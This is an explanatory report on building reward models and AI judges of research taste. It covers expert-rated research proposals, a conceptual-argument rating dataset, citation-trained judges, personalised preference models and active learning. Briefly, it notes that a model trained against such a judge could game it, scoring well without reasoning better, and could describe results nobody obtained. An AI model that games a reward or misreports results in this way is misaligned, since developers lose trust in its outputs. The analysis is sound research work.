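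The four most frequent proposals can also distort a model's score. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model and the oldest in the test, scored 62% when asked for its own opinion, the same as Opus 5. It scored 53% without the pairs containing those proposals.

When it could see the questions, Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs of proposals that answered different questions, but only 31% of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them to ignore this. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, a developer often compares several outputs for the same request, so a reward model with this bias would be least accurate on the comparisons it made most often.

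The models may have useful information that their overall preferences don't reflect. Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models mostly preferred the project they judged more important, and those judgements hardly predicted what the researchers preferred. A developer might therefore use a small set of expert labels to learn how much weight to give a model's separate scores for novelty, importance and feasibility. This should take far fewer labels than training a reward model from scratch, though 92 overlapping pairs are few even for estimating three weights.

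In Baig and colleagues' results, newer models did not reliably do better. The top three came out in June and July 2026, but Claude Opus 5, released later in July, scored 51%, while Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%. Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, which may be bad luck but could also come from a consistent bias like the preference for direct answers.

AI models therefore can't yet replace these researchers as a source of labels, but they might match a single expert working quickly. The held-out raters behind the 77% figure had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models judged them without any such discussion. Researchers working alone agreed with each other on only 53% of ordinary pairs.

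AI has done much better at research judgement when experiments determine the score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts. It needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert's run. But TasteVal told the models and experts which problem to work on, whereas the researchers in TASTE also had to judge whether a problem was worth working on.

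## Rating conceptual arguments: a dataset that rests on one main rater

The safety researchers in TASTE judged whole proposals, and often disagreed about how important or novel a project would be. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) gave raters the narrower task of judging how much one objection weakens one argument. These raters agreed much more closely than the TASTE researchers had, but Emery Cooper gave most of the ratings.

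### The task and the rubric

The dataset covers conceptual questions, which have no answer to look up and no accepted method of finding one. People can still make progress on them by arguing. Examples include whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory and many questions about the risks of future AI. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics.

Each item pairs a position with a critique of it. Many of the positions come from books, blogs and magazines, and AI models wrote about half of the critiques. A rater scores each critique from 0 to 1 on seven measures.

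| Measure | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
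| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality times strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and someone who had fully accepted the position should now believe it 25% less. In the rubric's example for centrality, a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X would lower Z to 50%, a third less, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3.

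Raters often split the product differently between strength and centrality. One may see a weak attack on a central claim where another sees a strong attack on a minor one, so Cooper and colleagues compare raters only on the product. To reach the overall score, the rater starts from the product and adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

One position in the dataset tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique objects that the second premise is already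 a moral claim, because it calls all her beliefs true, including her moral ones. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Both critiques open with the same sentence, so a rater has to follow the logic to tell them apart. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first critique 0.9.

### At least 120 hours of rating

The 2025 version contains 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. Cooper gave 946 of the ratings, Caspar Oesterheld 211, Alexander Kastner 130 and Linh Chi Nguyen 103, and two other people gave 68 between them. Many of the extra ratings went to the same 52 critiques, which the team used to test agreement, so only Cooper rated at least 609 of the critiques, or 64%.

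Rating a short critique of a short position takes 5 to 15 minutes on average. If every item were short, the total would be between

1,458 × 5 minutes ≈ 122 hours and 1,458 × 15 minutes ≈ 365 hours,

with Cooper's share between 79 and 237 hours. At $100 an hour, the ratings would have cost $12,000 to $36,000, or $8 to $25 each.

The real total must be higher. Some positions are essays of many pages. A single rating sometimes took more than 30 minutes, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the post that announced the dataset. The count of 1,458 also leaves out revised ratings, and the estimate excludes meetings and the work of collecting positions and choosing critiques.

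Two critiques of the same position make a pairwise comparison, so the 163 of the 442 positions with only one critique yield none. Cooper's ratings yield 856 comparisons, at about 6 to 17 minutes of her time each, compared with 59 minutes for a usable pair in TASTE. Part of the difference is that no pairs are filtered out, even those with scores as close as 0.45 and 0.43. Few positions have a good spread of strong and weak critiques, so a model would probably learn little from many of the 856 comparisons.

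### The test on 52 critiques

To find out how much the ratings depended on the rater, Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner all rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. Nobody saw anyone else's ratings at this stage, and Cooper did not know which critiques belonged to the test. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed.

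Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings lay from the group's final average. Half of this distance comes from the overall score and the rest from the other measures, so a distance of 0.1 means the ratings differ by about a tenth of the scale.

| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Raters' first ratings, range | 0.081–0.127 |
| Raters' final ratings, range | 0.058–0.069 |
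| Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper's ratings after checking them alone | 0.077 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The final average includes each rater's own score, which makes the human distances look smaller. Correcting for this would raise the final human distances to at most about 0.09, still little more than half of GPT-5's.

Cooper's first ratings of a larger set of critiques allow a comparison that doesn't depend on a group average. On the 209 critiques that she and Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 from hers, while GPT-5's were 0.208 from hers. On the critiques she and Kastner both rated, the distances were 0.159 for Kastner and 0.204 for GPT-5. On those she and Nguyen both rated, they were 0.151 for Nguyen and 0.211 for GPT-5. GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, was therefore about 30–50% further from Cooper than her colleagues were.

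The meetings took 42 to 48 hours of expert time if all six raters attended throughout, or nearly an hour per critique. Cooper had already gone over most of her ratings again beforehand, which cut their distance to the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. This would have taken 4 to 13 hours if a second reading lasts as long as a first. She could also see scores from the best AI judges, but felt that they added little to the benefit of checking. Some of the improvement may not be real, since Cooper could argue for her revised ratings in the meetings and pull the final average towards them. Even so, a buyer with a small budget should probably try a second reading by the same person before paying for a meeting, although in TASTE discussion made the researchers' confidence informative.

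### Agreeing about an argument but not its conclusion

To score a critique's strength, the rater imagines someone who found the attacked claims convincing and had not yet thought of any objection, then estimates how far the critique should change that person's mind. The score doesn't measure whether the position is true. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob replies that it fails when the amount of welfare is infinite. If Alice had limited her claim to finite cases, Bob's reply is almost irrelevant, and a utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism can both see that. Under the rubric, appeals to authority, such as pointing out that most philosophers reject a view, also earn no credit.

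This seems to have worked. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was right still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. In most of the large disagreements in the test, the raters ended up within 0.3 of each other, though 0.3 is still a sizeable gap on a scale from 0 to 1.

Three disagreements remained large after the meetings. In one, the raters continued to find each other's reading of the text implausible.

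Another case concerned the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to say only the first is free to walk. Cooper found this example much less persuasive than the others did and gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three colleagues gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

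The last disagreement concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic mix, if necessary by moving households and compensating them. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The rubric gives little credit for a point that anyone who held the position would already have taken into account, and the raters disagreed about whether this was one. Their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

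Sometimes a rater has to take a side. If a position depends on the existence of God and the critique only argues that God doesn't exist, the strength score has to reflect what the rater thinks of that argument. Cooper and colleagues found that such cases caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did, but they accept that other raters might have produced a different result.

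### Letting AI judges choose what people rate

AI models can write far more critiques than six people can read. Cooper and colleagues generated a large number with models, scored them all with their best AI judges, and kept those the judges disagreed on most. They then chose a varied and interesting subset by hand. This is close to active learning, except that several judges, rather than the model being trained, choose the items.

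The method saves expert time on obvious cases. If every good judge gives a critique 0.05, Cooper's rating will usually confirm that score. If one judge gives 0.1 and another gives 0.9, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a human rating can show which.

But judges that make the same mistake don't disagree, so this rule misses the errors they share. Cooper and colleagues partly made up for this by adding some critiques that the best judges had rated highly, including some that turned out to be bad. That still leaves out good critiques that all the judges rated poorly. The selection also distorts comparisons between models, because a judge that helped choose the items is tested on an unusual number of its own mistakes, while a newer model is not.

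The selection may also have made a critique's source a clue to its quality. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the team's long critiques are almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following the argument.

### What a few hundred ratings can teach

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train a judge on these ratings, using Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. Before training, the model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the human expert had rated at 0.1 or below, compared with 10% of equally poor critiques written by people. Fluent writing may have misled the model, but the way the critiques were selected could also explain the difference, since it favoured model-written critiques that AI judges overrate.

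After training, the model gave none of these critiques such a high score. It also kept its advantage over the untrained version when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not merely memorised phrases or a writing style. It could still be relying on another superficial feature that survives rewording.

The researchers measured success by how often the judge put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the gap between the expert's scores. Random guessing gives an error of about 0.17 on the 2025 version of the dataset. In the longest training run, the error on unseen critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.053. That run used 262 critiques for training and about 80 more to monitor progress. At 5 to 15 minutes per critique, rating them all would take an expert only 29 to 86 hours and cost $2,900 to $8,600 at $100 an hour.

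This is one of the more encouraging results for a developer with a small expert budget, but it comes from a single split of the data. Nobody has yet used the judge to train another model, and the researchers expect that a model trained with it would find many ways to score well without reasoning better.

### Newer models and the limit of the ratings

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, and its creators had named it LMCA. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a set of questions on decision theory and a test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built with Anthropic.

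In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, on a scale where random guessing scores 0. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues put the practical maximum at about 91, because they estimate that even a perfect judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. They expected models to start approaching that limit in about a year.

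The LMCA limit gives a rough idea of how much information one rating contains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. If noise in the ratings is all that keeps a perfect judge at 0.85, their reliability is

0.85² ≈ 0.72,

compared with 0.26 for a single NeurIPS reviewer. Under the bell-curve conversion, two raters would order a random pair of critiques the same way about 76% of the time, and two comparisons would match one error-free label. At $17 to $50 a comparison, an error-free one would cost roughly $30 to $100, far less than the $410 in the study of research ideas.

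The conversion is rough, because many scores lie close to zero instead of on a bell curve. The dataset also mixes nonsense with complete refutations, which makes agreement easier, and the cost is based on the lowest estimates of the raters' time. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that experts can judge a single objection more reliably than a whole research proposal. A developer might therefore get better labels by asking experts about particular objections to a proposal, though someone would still have to combine those labels into a verdict.

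### The case for one rater, and the risk

Relying on Cooper has advantages. She has applied the same rubric to hundreds of arguments, and for training, rating a new critique usually helps more than getting a second opinion on an old one. Her colleagues' ratings are also closer to hers than GPT-5's are, so a model trained on her ratings probably learns mostly a standard that she and her colleagues share.

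A model trained on Cooper's ratings would learn to give the critique in the freedom example 0.35, although her three colleagues scored it about twice as high. A test scored against her ratings would also count 0.35 as correct, so the error of 0.053 doesn't separate what the trained judge learned about arguments in general from what it learned about Cooper's opinions.

The existing data allow a better check. Oesterheld, Kastner and Nguyen have each rated more than 100 critiques, and the dataset keeps the ratings they gave before discussion. A developer could train a judge on Cooper's ratings alone and test it against her colleagues' ratings of critiques it has not seen. If the judge's ratings matched Cooper's wherever hers differed from her colleagues', it would have learned her personal views along with the shared standard. But the three are close colleagues who worked on the dataset with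 her, so identifying opinions that the whole team shares would require raters from outside the team.

In 2025 Cooper and colleagues planned to have second raters rate more of the dataset. But by August 2026 the average number of ratings per critique had fallen from 1.53 to 1.46, and Cooper had rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. The team had added new critiques faster than it added second ratings. This suits training, but makes it harder to tell whether a model that disagrees with Cooper is wrong.

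## Citation data first, then fifteen comparisons per researcher

Rating the conceptual arguments took one expert at least 79 hours, and probably far more. Two projects from 2026 tried to teach models to judge research with much less expert time. One used citation counts as labels and needed no expert input. The other collected 15 comparisons from each researcher and used them to adjust a model that had already learned general preferences from AI-written labels.

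### 720,341 comparisons and no raters

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, collected citation counts for 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the one with more citations as better. A pair qualified only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. For example, 100 citations against 75 would not qualify, because the gap is only 25% of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics and 10% in computer science.

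At the $50 per comparison that Si and colleagues paid reviewers, the same number of expert labels would cost $36 million and take about 760,000 hours. The citation labels required no new expert time, although training the larger judges used 128 high-end graphics processors.

The judge, SciJudge, is a language model that reads two papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons in writing and predicts which paper has more citations. In training, it answers eight times for each pair. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and reinforcement learning makes the correct answers more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair.

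Tong and colleagues tested the judge on each pair twice, swapping the order of the papers, and counted it as right only if it chose the more-cited paper both times. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule. The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter version.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
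| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the first test without special training. SciJudge's lead is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could be chance, and GPT-5.4 scored higher on computer science papers, 87.5% to 83.5%. So the training brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a much stronger one, but a developer who only wants to predict citations for AI papers might do as well with an existing model.

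The test on papers from 2025 matters more than the first one, because a language model's training data may include information about the success of older papers. SciJudge was trained only on citations to papers published up to 2024. On 194 pairs of papers published after the release of its base model, it scored 81.4%, up from 69.6% before training, so it had learned something about which new papers attract citations.

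It also doesn't seem to rely only on famous authors or popular fields. In one test, both papers in each pair came from the same computer scientist, quarter and subfield. In another, the paired papers had closely related topics. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on these tests.

The other results need more caution. The ICLR test paired papers from the top 10% of review scores with papers from the bottom 10%, and the typical gap was six points on a ten-point scale. Most readers in the field could probably tell which paper was better in many of those pairs. In biology, training increased the number of correctly ordered pairs by only nine out of 160.

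### Using the judge as a reward

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller SciJudge, with 4 billion parameters, to train models that propose research. Each model read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and wrote eight follow-up ideas, also as titles and abstracts. SciJudge compared all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of the other seven it beat.

A 30-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 such papers produced ideas that beat those of its untrained version for 81.5% of 200 test papers and 83.0% of 200 papers published later. But three AI models picked the winners by majority vote on which idea would get more citations, so the result shows that the trained model got better at writing ideas that AI systems expect to be cited.

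Much of that improvement didn't depend on citation data. When an untrained 4-billion-parameter model supplied the rewards instead of SciJudge, the ideas still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time. Citation training therefore added about 9 to 13 percentage points.

Nobody carried out any of the ideas, which is a serious gap because AI ideas lost their lead in the study by Si and colleagues once people tested them. The instructions also asked for an abstract like a typical paper's, which may encourage a model to describe successful results that nobody has obtained.

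### The case for citations, and the case against

Tong and colleagues treat citations as a community's verdict. They cite David Hume, who thought a standard of taste could come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Researchers tend to cite work they use or extend, so a paper's citation count combines the decisions of many people who know the field, and one person's odd opinion has little effect on it. Citations also come after the research is done, when readers can see whether the method worked, whereas reviewers of a proposal have to guess.

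Academics who try to define research quality usually leave out citations. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), they tend to focus on rigour, originality and significance. A careful paper on an unpopular question may score well on all three and still have few readers.

The most obvious problem for a reward model is that it may favour fashionable topics. Tong and colleagues print an example in which SciJudge correctly ranks a paper on an optimisation algorithm above one on generating training data. Its written reasons include the breadth of the topic, "citation momentum", and the prediction that algorithms will last longer than data pipelines, which change often. These are sensible reasons for predicting citations, but they are little help in judging whether either paper is sound. A model trained with this judge would be rewarded for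 proposing work on topics that many other people are about to study.

Some important papers also attract little notice at first. The papers from 2025 had been out for only about 7 to 19 months when Tong and colleagues counted their citations in July 2026. A paper that became influential in its fifth year would probably have counted as the worse of its pair. The authors acknowledge this limitation and suggest modelling how citations build up over time.

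Small fields provide few labels, and the rules for choosing pairs reduce the number further. No paper with fewer than 8 citations can be the preferred one in the training data, and the main test requires a gap of at least 32 citations. For 2025, Tong and colleagues wanted 200 pairs of mathematics papers but found only 104, even after lowering the minimum gap to 12. AI safety isn't one of the subfields they used for matching, so a safety paper would be paired with other papers on machine learning or AI in general, and might lose the comparison because fewer people work on safety.

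Citation data also contain almost no abandoned projects, so a judge can't learn much from them about which plans are too expensive or impossible to carry out. Tong and colleagues list experimental feasibility among the parts of scientific taste they have yet to cover.

### Predicting citations without seeing the results

SciJudge reads abstracts, which usually report results that a judge of proposals would not have. *TastyBench: Toward Measuring Research Taste in LLM* (2025), an early research update posted on LessWrong, tested whether models could predict citations from the method alone.

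For the test, the researchers started with 200 papers from January to March 2024 that had at least 20 citations each, and kept the 38 that presented new reinforcement-learning methods for mathematics, coding and reasoning. They ranked these by "citation velocity", the slope of a straight line fitted to each paper's citations over its first 15 months. An AI model then described each paper's core idea without its results, and other models compared the descriptions in pairs.

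Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally ineffective at predicting the ranking. It made no difference whether the researchers asked which project to pursue, which would maximise citation velocity or which had in fact gained citations faster. Longer summaries of 25 of the papers, with 300 to 400 words on the methods, did not help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss results, its ranking correlated at 0.525 with the real one. Under the bell-curve conversion, that is about 68% of pairs ordered correctly.

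This contrasts with SciJudge's 83%, but the two tests differ in several ways. TastyBench hid the results and kept to one narrow area, where a model gains nothing from knowing which topics are popular. It included papers with similar citation rates, whereas Tong and colleagues required large gaps. Its models weren't trained on citations, and better ones have since been released. With only 38 papers, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.16, so the test could have missed a weak ability. No human researchers took it, so it can't show that people would have done better.

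The contrast still suggests that SciJudge's accuracy depends partly on information that a proposal doesn't contain. Retesting SciJudge on abstracts with the results removed would show how much. Wen and colleagues' trained model, which predicted benchmark results from descriptions of ideas, was right on about 64% of pairs.

### Checking a citation judge against experts

A developer needs to know whether a citation judge prefers the same proposals as experts do. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) provide a small check in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*. They trained a model to write long-term research proposals and used SciJudge to compare these with reference proposals that an AI model had reconstructed from projects funded by the US National Science Foundation.

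Two researchers, one with more than 5 years of experience and the other with more than 15, judged some of the same pairs. SciJudge matched them on 46 of 60 judgements, or 77%. The researchers matched each other on 12 of 15, or 80%. Both rates are higher than the 53% to 58% agreement common for proposals and papers, but Kargupta and colleagues asked the researchers to predict citation impact. The researchers might have answered differently if asked which proposal was better.

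The pairs may also have been easy. In the full experiment, SciJudge chose the reference proposal over a small untrained model's 99.5% of the time, over GPT-4.1's 96% of the time and over the new model's 70% of the time. If the experts also usually preferred the references, a judge that always chose the reference could have agreed with them almost as often as SciJudge did. With only 15 shared pairs, the researchers' true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

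*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of expert judgements, in which 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-written ideas. Fourteen general-purpose AI models agreed with the experts on overall quality 59.5% to 72.6% of the time, counting ties as half. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where only three of the 14 models exceeded 60%.

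The experts agreed with each other on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. If errors explained all of that disagreement, even a perfect judge would match one expert on 68% of pairs, less than the best model's 72.6%. The two figures probably differ in how ties were counted, so they don't show that the model judges ideas better than the experts do. The study didn't include a citation-trained judge, but running SciJudge on the same 6,000 pairs would cost little and answer the question far better than 60 judgements can. General models do worse on safety proposals. In the test by Baig and colleagues, the best one matched experts' comparisons only 60% of the time.

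### Fifteen comparisons from each researcher

The second project used experts' own comparisons last, as a small correction. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly on quantum algorithms, a field with few public reviews. An AI model wrote proposals from real papers, turning their results into aims or hypotheses. Seven researchers each compared 25 pairs of these proposals in one sitting and gave their confidence in each choice. The method learned from the first 15 comparisons and was tested on the other 10.

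In the first of the method's three steps, a language model scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. Algorithmic complexity covers how well the proposal supports its claims to save computing resources. The scores are the same for every researcher.

To improve the scoring guidelines during training, Fan and colleagues gave a second model the finished paper, its citations and later discussion. This model used them to identify why the first model had misjudged a proposal, then revised the guidelines using only things a reader could see in a proposal. For example, the first model kept giving full marks for novelty to new arrangements of known methods, so the revised guidelines reserve a 3 for something like a new basic technique. The revisions reduced the average error on unseen proposals from 0.216 to 0.183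 points. However, the scores treated as correct also came from an AI model, so the lower error shows only closer agreement with another AI model's scores.

The next step is a general preference model, which compares two proposals by weighting their difference on each criterion and adding up the results. It can also apply rules for particular kinds of proposal. Three AI models voted on which proposal in each training pair was better, and they could see citations and other signs of how the field had received the work. The general model's training therefore used citations indirectly and included no expert comparisons.

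The personal step adjusts the weights to fit one researcher's 15 comparisons. If the same kind of error recurs, the method tries adding a personal rule. It keeps the rule only if the rule applies to at least five of the 15 comparisons, corrects at least one wrong prediction and makes no correct prediction wrong.

An invented example shows how the weights can reverse a choice. Proposal A scores one point higher than B on novelty but two points lower on generality, and they tie on everything else. If the general model gives novelty a weight of 0.6 and generality 0.2, the total is

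0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2,

so it prefers A. For a researcher whose comparisons suggest weights of 0.4 and 0.5, the total is

0.4 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.6,

and the model predicts B. Fifteen comparisons can be enough for such an adjustment because the method has only a few weights to change. Training a language model from scratch to judge proposals would take far more.

Fan and colleagues don't report how long the comparisons took. If each pair took nine minutes, as it did for Wen's experts, 15 comparisons would take about 2.3 hours and cost $230 at $100 an hour.

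### What seventy test pairs can show

A prediction counted as correct only if the method chose the researcher's preferred proposal in both orders. Pairs also counted for more when the researcher was more confident. Each pair's weight is 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the probability that the researcher's confidence implies for one of the two proposals. A choice made with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.8, four times that of a choice made with 60% confidence.

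| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| General model, no personal comparisons | 0.680 |
| General model with personal weights | 0.679 |
| Full method, with personal weights and rules | 0.693 |
| Full method, starting from a rubric-based AI judge | 0.667 |
| Full method, starting from SciJudge | 0.644 |
| GPT-5.5 shown the 15 comparisons | 0.479 |

Seven researchers had ten test pairs each, so each of the 70 pairs accounts for about 0.014 of the score if all have equal weight. The personal step improved the score by 0.013, or about one pair. The standard error of a single score is at least 0.055, so the real-researcher results can't show whether the 15 comparisons helped. If the two versions gave different answers on a tenth of all pairs, it would take more than 4,000 test pairs to have a good chance of detecting a true difference this small.

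The gap between SciJudge and the general model as starting points is about three or four pairs. If the two versions disagreed on ten pairs and one was right on seven of them, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. SciJudge was also at a disadvantage because Fan and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter version, which received only a title, abstract and date. The result gives no reason to prefer citation data as a starting point, but it doesn't show that citation data are worse.

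The general model's score of 0.680 is more informative. Its answer always reverses when the proposals are swapped, so guessing would score about 0.5, and the model scored roughly three standard errors above that. These researchers' choices were therefore partly predictable from AI scores and AI votes.

The gap of 0.214 between the full method and GPT-5.5 is also too large to explain easily by chance. But a prompted language model can change its answer when the order changes, and each contradiction counts as an error. Some of GPT-5.5's low score may therefore reflect inconsistency rather than how well it understood the researchers.

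Other results offer some support for the personal step. With a smaller language model, GPT-5.4 mini, the score on real researchers rose from 0.538 with no comparisons to 0.613 after 15, a gain of about five pairs. The score was 0.648 after 13, so these figures are unstable. Fan and colleagues also simulated 50 researchers based on the publication records of prominent quantum scientists. The full method scored 0.588 on these simulated researchers, and the general model scored 0.537. That comparison used 500 test pairs, but simulated researchers may be more predictable than real ones.

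### When experts want different things

Two of the seven researchers, U04 and U05, judged the same ten test pairs and made opposite choices on five. In one pair, U04 preferred a provably efficient algorithm and U05 preferred Quantum Hamiltonian Descent, a method for solving optimisation problems. A model that gives everyone the same answer can match only one of them on each of those five pairs, so it can match at most 15 of their 20 choices, however many labels it learns from.

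The general model matched 11 of the 20 choices. The full method matched 14, and it correctly predicted both researchers' choices on three of the five pairs where they disagreed. U04's score rose from 4 to 8 out of 10, while U05's fell from 7 to 6. Personal adjustment therefore helped overall, but the full method still did slightly worse than the best possible shared model would have.

The two researchers made opposite choices in five of ten comparisons. This doesn't prove that they have different values, because random choices would produce about as many disagreements. Better evidence is that the method partly predicted the disagreements from 15 other comparisons by each researcher, which it couldn't do if the choices were random. But these are only two researchers, whom Fan and colleagues picked as an illustration, and nobody asked them to judge the same pairs again later.

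The safety researchers in TASTE also sometimes disagreed because they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Such differences change what an agreement rate means. The usual noise formula treats every disagreement as a mistake. Suppose instead that experts belong to two equally large groups with different values, which prefer opposite proposals on some share d of pairs. If each expert reports their own considered preference correctly with probability q, then

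2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2q − 1)² × (1 − d).

An agreement rate of 68% fits several combinations of q and d. The last column of the table shows how often a shared model could match an expert's considered preference if it had unlimited labels.

| Cause of disagreement | Experts report their own preference correctly | Pairs on which the groups differ | Best a shared model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
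| Mistakes only | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 89% | 40% | 80% |
| Values only | 100% | 64% | 68% |

Kappa is 0.36 in all three rows, so you can't distinguish them with an ordinary study of agreement. In the first row, more labels eventually remove the errors, but in the last, the shared model is still wrong for at least one person on 64% of pairs, however many labels are collected. The earlier estimates of how many labels match one error-free label therefore apply only to disagreement caused by mistakes.

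Some questions about a proposal still have one right answer, such as whether the method will work and, for the most part, whether someone has already tried it. There may be no single right answer to how much novelty is worth a lower chance of success. Fan and colleagues' method separates the two kinds of question fairly well by using shared scores for each criterion and personal weights for combining them. It would be more convincing if experts had checked the shared scores.

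Recording who gave each label costs almost nothing and prepares a developer for differences in values, because the same labels can then train one shared model or several personal ones. If the developer pools all the labels without looking at who gave them, the experts who supplied the most will decide how much novelty or safety counts, as two researchers largely did in TASTE.

Personal models are most clearly useful for helping individual researchers choose what to read or work on. Fan and colleagues tried this with 20 researchers in quantum science, computer science, statistics and medicine. Their system mixed suggestions from the personal model and a prompted language model without showing which was which. In direct comparisons where one suggestion attracted more interest, it was the personal model's 68% of the time. The researchers might have opened, edited or adopted a suggestion, but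 the study didn't track the outcome of the research.

A personal model has a drawback for training a model to do better research, because it learns whatever predicts a researcher's choices, including the researcher's consistent mistakes. If a researcher always overrates ambitious plans, their 15 comparisons will look like a taste for ambition, and they will give the same answers if asked again a month later. Only the results of the research could show that they had overrated those plans.

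## How active learning chooses which comparisons to buy

Fan and colleagues trained on the first 15 pairs that each researcher compared. Active learning would instead choose the pairs, so that experts spend their time on labels that improve the reward model more. Two hundred proposals make 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible pairs, and judging them all at 20 minutes each would take more than 6,600 hours.

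### The loop

1. Collect the unlabelled pairs in a pool. Set aside a random sample for testing, and have experts label another small random sample.
2. Train several reward models on those labels.
3. Score every pair left in the pool with a selection rule, and rank the pairs.
4. Send the top-ranked pairs to the experts as a batch.
5. Add the new labels to the old ones and retrain the models.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out or no remaining pair is worth an expert's time.

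The first labels should be chosen at random because a model with no training data can't usefully predict which labels would improve it. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) introduced one of the main selection rules, found that it sometimes did badly on the first few labels, and recommended picking those at random.

The loop needs several reward models because a single model's score doesn't show how much that score would change with different training. Training several large language models would be expensive, so *RewardUQ* (2026) compares cheaper methods. One keeps a pretrained language model fixed and trains 20 small networks (heads) on top of it. Each head starts from different random values, and a penalty keeps it close to them. The heads tend to give similar scores where the training labels determine the score, and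 different scores elsewhere. The average of their scores serves as the reward, and the standard deviation measures model uncertainty, the uncertainty that more labels would remove.

Adding a constant to every score a head gives doesn't change its predictions, so two heads could agree on every comparison and still give very different scores. RewardUQ's training therefore also pulls scores toward zero. Another solution is to measure how much the heads disagree about the difference between two outputs' scores, since subtracting cancels any constant.

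No method in RewardUQ was best in every test. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, here on about 26 million comparisons. This matters when the budget is small, because it is much easier to adjust an existing reward model with a few hundred expert labels than to train a new one.

Labelling in batches saves experts from waiting for the models to retrain after every answer, but the top 50 pairs may all provide nearly the same information. For example, if the models' predictions differ for one unusual proposal, every pair containing it may rank highly. A buyer can limit how often each proposal appears, as Baig and colleagues did when they assembled TASTE.

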